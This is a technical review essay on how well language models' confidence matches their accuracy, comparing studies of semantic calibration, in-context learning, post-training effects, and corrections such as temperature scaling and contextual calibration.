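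The grouping method depended on the kind of answer. When a model gave a bare number, or a number at the end of its reasoning, software extracted it and standardised the notation. When it answered in a full sentence, a second language model, Qwen3-14B, shortened the sentence to the core answer. For factual questions, Qwen3-14B also judged whether two answers agreed, because answers such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" mean the same thing but are different strings. Grouping mistakes would distort the results. For example, if Qwen3-14B split one meaning into two groups, the measured confidence would be too low.

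The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality holds for these groups as well as for single labels. The adjustment now adds a number t to the log probability of every string in the largest group, then renormalises. This number is the same for every string in the group but can differ between levels of confidence. The model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its log loss. The proof works for any grouping rule, even one that sorts answers by their first letter, so it cannot by itself explain why models should be calibrated for some groupings and not for others.

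### Predicting the answer before writing it

The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues propose depends on how a language model would have to make such an adjustment. A model generates one token at a time, so it can make "Paris" a less likely final answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. They prove that the right change is to multiply each candidate token's probability by

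1 + (eᵗ − 1)g

and renormalise, where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if that token comes next.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.35, "Rome" with 0.15 and "The" with 0.50. Answers that start with "The" go on to name Paris 70% of the time and Rome otherwise, so the model's total confidence in Paris is 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.70. To lower this to 0.60, eᵗ must be about 0.643, which gives multipliers of 0.643 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0.75 for "The". After renormalising, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. In answers that start with "The", the same rule lowers the chance of "Paris" from 0.70 to 0.60 when the model reaches the name of the city, so the total becomes 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60.

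To apply this rule, a model needs the values of g, so it must be able to predict which answer it will give, though it need not identify the correct one. This seems easy for a question about a capital city, even before the model writes the first token. It may be impossible for a long calculation, because the result depends on steps that the model has not yet written.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a condition they can test. A base model should be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it could easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. They derived three predictions:

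- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Post-training that uses something other than log loss can break calibration.
- Written reasoning can break it too, because the model cannot foresee its conclusion.

Much of this mechanism is conjecture, apart from the equivalence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from the values of g, but a network might not learn an adjustment even if it could represent it.

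The argument also covers only the top answer. Correcting the whole distribution over answers would take a far larger family of adjustments, which Nakkiran and colleagues think is too large to learn. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration over the whole distribution by mapping sampled responses to categories, such as a rating from one to five or a decision to call a tool, and found that models were miscalibrated on many tasks. This result is compatible with the theory, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the probability of the second or third answer.

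### How the experiments worked

Nakkiran and colleagues used four sets of questions with open-ended answers. GSM8K contains school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics. TriviaQA contains trivia, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers selected because they were hard for OpenAI's models at the time. The researchers drew 10,000 questions from each set, or used the whole set if it was smaller.

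Every prompt had five worked examples in one of three styles. The concise style gives only the final answer, and the sentence style gives it in a complete sentence. The chain-of-thought style, used only for the two math datasets, has the model write out its reasoning before answering. In one GSM8K example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The concise prompt gives only the total, "72", while the chain-of-thought prompt also shows the arithmetic. The example sentences vary in phrasing so that models will word their own answers in different ways.

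The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The main text names Gemini as one of the families, but the appendix lists Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 instead. The other base models are Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Mistral and Llama 3.1. Including the post-trained versions and the different styles, there were more than 650 evaluations. All the listed models have downloadable weights, so the study does not cover the strongest commercial systems.

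The error measure was a smooth ECE with a smoothing width of 0.05. By the bound that Nakkiran and colleagues cite, a score of 0.02 at this width guarantees only that the predictions are within about 0.07, on average, of perfectly calibrated ones.

### Base models that answer directly

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave concise or full-sentence answers, on all four sets of questions. The scores for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical of the pattern:

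| Model and style | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, concise | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain-of-thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, concise | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain-of-thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The first two rows agree closely. Full sentences can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the probabilities of individual strings differ greatly between the two styles, but the share of the largest group stays calibrated. The agreement also suggests that mistakes in grouping were not a serious problem.

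Among base models giving direct answers, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a proxy for scale. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were mostly well calibrated. A weak model can be well calibrated if its answers vary widely. If its most common answer to a hard question makes up only 10% of its samples, and such answers are right 10% of the time, it is calibrated despite its low accuracy. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions found that larger base models were better calibrated, so the lack of a trend here may be specific to this way of measuring confidence.

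*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides independent support, although it used multiple-choice questions and measured the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.04 and 0.10. Gemma 3 27B had the largest error, while the 4B version had an error of 0.06, so larger models were not reliably better calibrated here either.

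The same base models were poorly calibrated when they stated their confidence in words. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them for a percentage for each answer option in turn, the errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether training could calibrate stated confidence, and their theory gives no reason to expect base models to state calibrated confidence.

Counting samples introduces its own bias. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that the largest group's share is too high on average if the same samples are used both to pick the largest group and to measure its share. Suppose a model's real probabilities for two answers are both 0.5. In 50 samples, one answer will usually lead by chance, and the larger share will average about 0.56. The bias nearly vanishes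 when one answer is much more likely than the others.

Wang and colleagues also picked the answer using half of the samples and measured its share in the other half. Across 15 combinations of model and question set, this lowered the ECE by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points. The bias is therefore too small to change the main result, but it is as large as many of the differences between well-calibrated models. It also makes models look more confident than they are, so some base models with nearly perfect scores may be slightly underconfident on close questions.

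### Models with further training

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. To find out which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B, a base model, with two models derived from it. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training with log loss on example instructions and responses. The second had gone through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

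The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because the preference objective is not a proper loss. If people always prefer the likelier of two answers, DPO can keep raising that answer's probability well past how often it is right. However, the comparison covers only one lineage of small models. The theory also only removes the reason to expect calibration after such training; it doesn't imply that the model must become overconfident.

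In their earlier preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed reinforcement learning for the loss of calibration. The abstract of the version they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead refers to instruction-tuning procedures in general. The new wording covers DPO, which skips the usual reinforcement learning step, but taken literally it also covers SFT, which harmed calibration much less in the Mistral comparison.

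The post-trained models' prompts also differed from the base models', which may have affected calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues gave the post-trained models the five examples in a chat format, with explicit instructions about the style of answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran post-trained models with and without the chat format and found that the extra training had the larger effect. On average, it raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7.

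The very large errors for concise answers in the table need another explanation, at least in part, and it may be how the answers were filtered. An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives the same answer almost every time and is almost always marked wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues report that some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for only the answer. The researchers discarded concise answers to mathematical questions if the first line was longer than about 15 characters. The remaining answers may have been unrepresentative, so these scores are poor evidence of how overconfident the models would normally be.

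However, newer commercial models show large errors on one of the same question sets without such a filter. Wang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each SimpleQA question from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found ECEs between 0.18 and 0.52. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most common answer made up 84% of the samples on average but was right for only 48% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a similar gap for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Average agreement was 0.89 and accuracy was 0.48.

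### Models that write out their reasoning

Base models became underconfident on the two math datasets when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but much less than 100% of the samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples reach the correct number and the other 20 make assorted mistakes, the confidence is 0.60. That figure is reasonable for a single sample, but the measure scores the most common answer, which is right nearly every time on questions like this one.

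The same base models were calibrated on math questions when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the miscalibration. They got fewer questions right that way, but their sampled answers also varied more, so their confidence matched their lower accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. In the Qwen3 results, reasoning made calibration much worse for the base models but was associated with lower calibration error for the post-trained ones.

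In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) present the clearest challenge to the third prediction. They tested agreement between answers on seven sets of questions, mainly in science and mathematics. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest set to 2,403 on GPQA. They concluded that agreement gives well-calibrated confidence even when models write long chains of dependent steps.

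The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Müller, Popovič and colleagues left base models out of this part of their work because those models did not understand the long tasks well enough, so they did not test the setting in which Nakkiran and colleagues found consistent underconfidence. They also used ten samples per prompt, and for multiple-choice questions they had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, which is a different task from producing an answer.

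Their evidence also includes a correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This correlation would be perfect even for a badly overconfident model whose accuracy was always half its confidence. Their results do show that reasoning does not necessarily destroy the link between agreement and accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted only that reasoning can break calibration, and a model could be calibrated for reasons outside the theory.

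### A test of the mechanism

The theory also makes the more specific prediction that calibration should be good where a model can easily predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a frozen network. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from a base model, kept only the final values, and trained the added weights to produce those values from the question alone. In the chain-of-thought case, the adapted model had to predict the result of the reasoning without writing it out. The training used the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it needed no answer key.

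They then measured how far the adapted model's predictions were from the real distribution of answers, on 2,000 questions that they had held back:

KL gap = average log loss on the model's own answers − entropy of those answers

A gap of zero means that the adapted model predicts the original model's answers as well as anyone could without seeing the reasoning.

They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles. Among the 15 combinations of model and style, those with a small KL gap also had a small calibration error. Only the chain-of-thought combinations and the smallest model answering in full sentences had large gaps and large errors.

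The correlation supports the theory, but less strongly than 15 data points might suggest, because most of it comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly. Anything else that differs between those styles could also produce it. The smallest model's failure on full sentences is stronger evidence, because it involved no written reasoning and the adapter still detected it. That failure is also an exception to the finding that base models are calibrated at every size. More such cases, on other sets of questions, would test the theory much better.

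### What the five examples contribute

The theory applies to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model can be calibrated on several sets of questions at once if it can recognise which set a question belongs to, since it could then adjust its confidence for each set. Recognising the set seems easy for word problems and trivia.

They also expect trouble with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the most frequent answer in human text is often false. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), panels of models voted on an answer, and the winning answer's share of the vote tended to be too high on TruthfulQA but too low on TriviaQA and GSM8K. This is only indirect support, because a panel of models is a different setting from repeated samples of one base model.

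The largest gap in the evidence concerns in-context learning itself. All the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues used five examples, so they cannot show how calibration changes with more examples or with none. The examples also carry little information about the answers. Knowing that Natalia sold 72 clips does not help a model work out how many pages James writes in a year, and one trivia answer is little help with the next. The examples mainly show the model whether to answer with a number, a phrase or a sentence.

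Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base models on MMLU and found them fairly well calibrated without any worked examples. This result also suggests that the knowledge behind the models' probabilities came from pretraining.

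## The evidence that predictions from a few examples are miscalibrated

Some researchers hold that examples in a prompt make a model more accurate without making its confidence trustworthy. This view comes largely from a study that Zhang and colleagues posted in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024. They found that the first few examples often made calibration worse, and that calibration error fell only with more examples. They also reported that having the model write out its reasoning, or training it further, could worsen calibration.

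The models they tested are now old. They mainly used Meta's LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and later added LLaMA-2, Mistral and several chat models of about 7 billion parameters. Each figure is an average of ten runs, calculated with ten confidence bins.

### How the error rises and falls

In four of the tasks, the model had to give a label straight away. It marked film reviews as positive or negative in SST-2, judged whether a passage supported a claim in CB and RTE, and identified the topic of a news story in AGNews. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for LLaMA-30B.

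| Task | Measure | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| | ECE | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| CB | Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.696 | 0.789 | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| | ECE | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.216 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| RTE | Accuracy | 0.672 | 0.742 | 0.747 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| | ECE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
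| AGNews | Accuracy | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| | ECE | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

On film reviews, a single example raised accuracy by 32 percentage points but doubled the calibration error. With eight examples, the error returned to its level with no examples. On CB, one example more than quadrupled the error, and eight examples brought it only about halfway back down. On AGNews, by contrast, one example improved both accuracy and calibration.

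The smaller models followed the same pattern, though not on every task. In ten of the twelve combinations of three model sizes and four tasks, the error was lower with eight examples than with one. In eight of the twelve, the error with eight examples was still higher than with none.

Some of these numbers are uncertain because two tables report different errors for LLaMA-30B. For SST-2 with eight examples, the main table gives 0.080 and an appendix table gives 0.287. For CB, the main table gives 0.181 and the appendix gives 0.359. The main table is more believable for SST-2 because its figures change smoothly and resemble those of the two smaller models.

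Most of the error on SST-2 must be underconfidence rather than overconfidence. A model that is right 93% of the time can be overconfident by at most 7 points on average, even if it gives every answer with complete certainty. The ECE with one example was 16.3 points, so at least 9.3 of them came from answers that were right more often than the model's confidence implied. By the same arithmetic, underconfidence accounts for at least 4.4 of the 8.0 points with eight examples.

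CB looks similar, with LLaMA-30B averaging 0.63 confidence and 0.81 accuracy when given four examples. Part of that gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues recorded confidence. Their average for AGNews with no examples is 0.214, but the top one of four labels must have a probability of at least 0.25 if the four add up to one. They apparently did not rescale the label probabilities, so some of the missing confidence may have gone to words that were not labels.

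### Why the error can be low without any examples

When a model is given no examples, a low calibration error often means that its accuracy and confidence are both low. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B each classified 48.3% of the film reviews correctly without examples, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Their ECEs were only 0.038 and 0.051 because their confidence was about as low as their accuracy.

With eight examples, LLaMA-7B was right 95.4% of the time and its ECE rose to 0.064. Its calibration was worse by that measure, but its probabilities were far more useful. A forecaster who always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 nats, while one who is right 95.4% of the time and always states 89% confidence has a log loss of about 0.21.

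The change in calibration error from zero examples to one is therefore a poor guide to whether examples damage a model's probabilities, because the first example mostly shows the model what kind of answer to give. On AGNews, LLaMA-30B's average confidence rose from 0.21 with no examples to 0.82 with one, and then only to 0.87 with eight. The change from one example to eight is more informative, and over that range the error usually falls.

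Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that calibration error falls steadily as examples are added. Zhang and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on that result and gives a small model only one or two examples could get worse calibration than with none.

### Different examples and repeated ones

A longer prompt might improve calibration whatever it contains. Zhang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with LLaMA-7B by filling the prompt with copies of one example. They repeated the review together with its label in one version, and in the other repeated only the review and gave the label once, at the end.

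The ECE was 0.064 with eight different examples, 0.111 with eight copies of a labelled review, and 0.219 with eight copies of an unlabelled one. Prompt length alone therefore does not explain the improvement.

The researchers say the error first rises and then falls under all these conditions. Their figures support this for the different examples and, more weakly, for the labelled copies. For the unlabelled copies, the error rose from 0.098 to 0.208 with two copies and then stayed near 0.22.

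### Written reasoning and further training

Calibration errors were also large on four sets of questions for which the models wrote an explanation before answering. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 36% with no examples to 65% with eight, while its ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.289. With four examples, its ECE was above 0.15 on all four sets. The models were overconfident here, and on Commonsense QA nearly all of the two larger models' answers had a confidence above 0.8.

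The right answer to one question, about what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralysed, is "analyse". LLaMA-7B chose "go somewhere" with a confidence of 0.50, and LLaMA-13B chose "hear news" with 0.87. LLaMA-30B chose "go somewhere" with 0.97, after writing that a blind and paralysed person can go somewhere to see things. Zhang and colleagues found more of these confident mistakes as they increased the size of the model or the number of examples.

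Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models become underconfident when they reason, but the two groups measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Zhang and colleagues took the probability of the answer token after the model had written one explanation, which usually settles the answer. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to option A in 60% of samples, and each time the model then gives A a probability of 0.97. The 60% share is the better measure of how sure the model was before it started writing.

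The experiment also does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because Zhang and colleagues report no results for these questions without the explanations. The difficulty of the questions and the written reasoning could each account for some of the error.

Their claim about further training is broader than their figures for direct answers allow. They write that chat models are more accurate but less calibrated than the base models they came from. Two of the chat models, LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna, derive from LLaMA-2-7B. These are the ECEs with eight examples:

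| Task | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| CB | 0.222 | 0.170 | 0.181 |
| RTE | 0.083 | 0.172 | 0.052 |
| AGNews | 0.053 | 0.127 | 0.109 |

The chat models did worse in only three of the eight comparisons. With a single example on SST-2, the base model had an error of 0.180, while both chat models had errors near 0.03. Zhang and colleagues say the harm was greatest on the reasoning questions, which is probably the basis for their general statement.

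Later comparisons are also mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened calibration in all six of their models on multiple-choice questions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the task of identifying what a user wants. Tuning raised the ECE in five pairs and lowered it in three, including from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B. Neither study gave the models examples, and the second used only an approximate measure of confidence.

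### Temperature scaling and scaling-binning

If a model's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, a fitted correction should fix it. The best-known correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a number T before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a T below 1 sharpens them. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on some labelled data.

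With two labels and T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a confidence of 0.70 becomes 0.60. The top answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The method has only one number to adjust, which is a weakness if a model is overconfident in some predictions and underconfident in others. If a model is right 80% of the time both at a confidence of 0.95 and at 0.70, then T = 2 nearly corrects the first group but makes the second more underconfident.

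Scaling-binning also fits a function to the confidences on labelled data, but then sorts the results into bins with equal numbers of predictions and replaces each value with the average for its bin. If the function gives 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 for the four predictions in a bin, the method reports 0.89 for all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on LLaMA-2-7B. They fitted the correction in three ways: once without examples, separately for each number of examples, and separately for each prompt. The table gives the ECEs for the per-prompt correction, which is the most closely tailored.

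| Task | Examples | No correction | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| | 8 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.009 |
| CB | 1 | 0.316 | 0.217 | 0.088 |
| | 8 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.069 |
| RTE | 1 | 0.110 | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| | 8 | 0.120 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
| AGNews | 1 | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| | 8 | 0.123 | 0.080 | 0.017 |

Temperature scaling usually helped a little. Some of the averages printed in the paper are too high and understate the benefit. For SST-2 with a separate temperature for each number of examples, the printed average is 0.139, but the six figures in that row average 0.082, which is better than the 0.099 with no correction.

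Scaling-binning did much better on SST-2 and AGNews. With eight examples, its error on RTE was still 0.117, although Zhang and colleagues say it brought every error below 0.1.

The very low errors may also overstate how well the method would work on new data. The SST-2 accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of 300 reviews. On 300 predictions that are right about 75% of the time, even a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of 0.02 or more by chance, which is well above the reported 0.004.

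The results for the two corrections also leave out log loss, so they do not show whether the corrected probabilities still help to tell good answers from bad ones. Both methods need labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, so neither fixes the miscalibration of a model used off the shelf.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may be fundamentally different from ordinary supervised learning, where temperature scaling works well. Later results make this doubtful. Dhar and colleagues fitted a temperature to the prompt's own examples and cut the average error of Google's Gemma-4-E4B from 20.9% to 7.6%. Newer models may be more uniformly overconfident, which a single temperature can fix.

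### In-context learning compared with fine-tuning

Someone with only a few dozen labelled examples could put some of them in the prompt or train the model on them. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023; published in conference proceedings in 2025) compared these options, mainly on Flan-T5-large, a small instruction-tuned model from Google with 783 million parameters.

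They tested it with no examples, with three examples in the prompt, after fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning on prompts that themselves contained three examples. For fine-tuning they used 50 labelled items per task, or 800 for Manifestos, which sorts sentences from party manifestos into eight policy areas. These are the ECEs on five of their seven tasks:

| Task | No examples | Three examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with examples |
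|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (ANLI) | 0.356 | 0.351 | 0.316 | 0.280 |
| Five-point sentiment (SST-5) | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.403 | 0.360 |
| Intent detection (NLU++) | 0.231 | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| Manifestos | 0.432 | 0.476 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| Hate speech | 0.318 | 0.271 | 0.354 | 0.193 |

Putting three examples in the prompt clearly lowered the error on two tasks, but on the others it made little difference or raised the error somewhat. On Manifestos, three examples can illustrate at most three of the eight policy areas, and the model classified only 19% of the sentences correctly. Its ECE of 0.476 means that its confidence was still high. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about two thirds.

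Fine-tuning did not reliably improve calibration. On five-point sentiment, it left accuracy at about 50% and more than doubled the calibration error. Li and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on whether the model had already been trained on the task, since Flan-T5's training included several of these data sets. On familiar tasks, more training mostly raised the model's confidence in what it had already learned. On unfamiliar tasks, it roughly doubled accuracy for Manifestos, from 19% to 38%, and cut the calibration error by more than half. They therefore recommend fine-tuning for unfamiliar tasks, and examples in the prompt plus a correction for familiar ones.

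The table leaves out SST-2 and RTE because their published calibration errors cannot be right. For SST-2 with three examples, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.2%, a log loss of 0.135 and an ECE of 0.915. A log loss of 0.135 implies that the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.87 on average, so its average confidence was also at least 0.87. With confidence that high and an accuracy of 95.2%, the ECE can be at most about 0.17. RTE has the same problem, with a reported ECE of 0.815 and a limit of about 0.37.

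The other figures are possible, but mistakes this large make the whole set less trustworthy. The paper also counts any ECE below 0.2 as well calibrated, which is very generous because a model can meet that standard while its confidence is off by an average of 19 percentage points.

### Averaging over several prompts

Li and colleagues propose self-ensembling, a remedy that needs no extra labels. The user asks one model the same question several times, varying the examples, the wording or both, and then combines the probabilities.

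They compared three ways of combining them. Suppose three prompts give "positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40:

- Averaging all three gives 0.75.
- Majority voting picks "positive" and averages only the prompts that agree, which gives 0.925.
- The maximum rule takes the highest probability that each label received from any prompt, here 0.95 for "positive" and 0.60 for "negative", and rescales them to 0.61 and 0.39.

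The maximum rule lowered calibration error the most. When both the examples and the wording varied, it cut the error for in-context learning from 0.476 to 0.193 on Manifestos and from 0.271 to 0.160 on hate speech. Majority voting left the error almost unchanged, which makes sense because it discards the disagreement between prompts. Li and colleagues report an average reduction of 43% across methods and tasks.

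The maximum rule sharply lowers confidence whenever the prompts disagree, whether or not the model was overconfident. This is partly why it works on these tasks, where the model was badly overconfident and almost anything that lowered its confidence would have helped. The same rule could easily worsen calibration on the film reviews where LLaMA was underconfident. On five-point sentiment, it also lowered the F1 score, a measure that weights all categories equally, from 37.6 to 33.8.

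Temperature scaling beat self-ensembling in all twelve comparisons that Li and colleagues ran. It reduced the error from 0.474 to 0.080 for in-context learning on Manifestos. They stress that the method needs labelled data and can fail if those data are unbalanced. In their example of this failure, the error was exactly 0.933 for four methods with very different accuracies, which looks more like a broken calculation than a typical result.

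### How much of the error is real

Small test sets account for some of the reported error, because chance differences inflate ECE. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for CB are consistent with a test set of only 56 items. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 56 predictions evenly over the seven bins between 0.3 and 1, its ECE would average about 0.12. LLaMA-30B had an ECE of 0.181 with eight examples, so about two thirds of that could be noise.

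Chance is a less plausible explanation for the errors in the larger tests. For 300 film reviews spread over the five bins above 0.5, chance produces an ECE of about 0.04, well below the 0.163 that LLaMA-30B had with one example. Even on CB, noise does not explain an error of 0.312. The rise in ECE after the first example is real on these tasks, although much of it occurs because the model goes from useless to useful.

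Zhang and colleagues also conclude that base models are calibrated once they have enough examples to perform well. With eight examples, LLaMA-30B's calibration errors on SST-2, RTE and AGNews were between 0.047 and 0.080. These results are close to those that led Nakkiran and colleagues to call base models calibrated with five examples. The two studies disagree less about base models that answer directly than their abstracts suggest. The evidence of miscalibration comes more from very short prompts, written reasoning and unfamiliar tasks.

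### Newer models

Measurements on more recent models give stronger evidence of miscalibration. Dhar and colleagues tested four models with randomly chosen examples and found average calibration errors between 10.2% and 25.7% before any correction, including 12.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, adding examples generally raised accuracy but only mildly reduced calibration error. On a test of when to call a software tool, its calibration error grew with more examples while its accuracy held steady.

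Examples do not reliably improve stated confidence either. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) asked three models how sure they were, with and without three examples in the prompt, and scored their stated confidence by squared loss. With the examples, all three did slightly worse on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-8B's loss rose from 0.246 to 0.272, but a little better on the word problems of GSM8K.

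An older paper, *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024), suggests why more examples might not remove all of the miscalibration. It found that extra examples lowered the ECE but not a second measure, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Its explanation is that examples help on questions the model can answer but may also raise its confidence on questions it cannot. The second measure, however, penalizes even a perfectly calibrated model. One that is right 70% of the time and always gives a probability of 0.7 would score 0.5, because its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

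The models that Dhar and colleagues tested had all been post-trained, as had the models asked to state their confidence. Their errors may come from post-training rather than from in-context learning, so these findings do not overturn the better results for base models.

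## The view that the error lies in skewed label probabilities and can be corrected

A language model might rank film reviews correctly from harshest to kindest and still call too many of them positive. Some researchers think many errors in in-context learning are of this kind. In their view, the model has learned how inputs relate to labels, but its label prior is skewed, partly by the examples in the prompt. If they can measure the skew, they can divide it out of the model's probabilities without retraining the model.

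### Where the skew comes from

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3 was skewed towards labels that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or had names common in ordinary text. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative, so position had more effect than frequency. On DBPedia, a set of texts in which 14 topics are equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

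These influences mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 often gave "positive" a high probability, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

To measure the skew, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" where the test review would go. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability it received for "N/A". If a real review gets 0.70 for "positive", dividing gives 0.70/0.618 = 1.13 for "positive" and 0.30/0.382 = 0.79 for "negative", which become 0.59 and 0.41 when rescaled to sum to 1. In practice they averaged the label probabilities from "N/A" and two other inputs without content.

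The correction raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples in the prompt. It also cut the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. The model had little to gain where it already did well. With eight film reviews in the prompt, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

### The correction and its assumption

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) derives the correction from Bayes' rule. Let p stand for the model's probabilities and q for the true ones. For an input x and a label y,

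p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

q(y | x) = q(x | y) × q(y) / q(x)

Here p(y) is the model's label prior, q(y) is the label's true share, and p(x | y) is the probability of that input among inputs with label y. Suppose that p(x | y) equals q(x | y), so the model is wrong only about how common the labels are. Statisticians call this label shift. Dividing the equation for q by the equation for p then gives

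q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × q(y) / p(y)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The correction multiplies each label's probability by its true share over the model's share.

Suppose the model's prior is 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative", but the two labels are equally common. If the model gives a review a 0.8 probability of being positive, it has only repeated its prior, and the correction gives 0.8 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.5 for "positive" and 0.2 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.5 for "negative". When the corrected values are rescaled to sum to 1, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.83, and a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

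The researchers tested the assumption on GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it four labelled film reviews in various proportions and orders, then measured how often a random positive review got a higher probability of being positive than a random negative one. This measure, the AUROC, was typically above 0.95 for every kind of prompt. The F1 score, which depends on the labels the model chose, averaged less than 0.8 for most prompts and varied much more. A skewed prior would produce this combination, because it multiplies every review's odds by the same number without changing their ranking.

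A good ranking does not prove the assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. If a model squared all its odds, 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.80) would become 16 to 1 (0.94), but the ranking would stay the same. The AUROC results are therefore good evidence that a better cut-off would fix the classifications, but weak evidence that the corrected probabilities would be calibrated.

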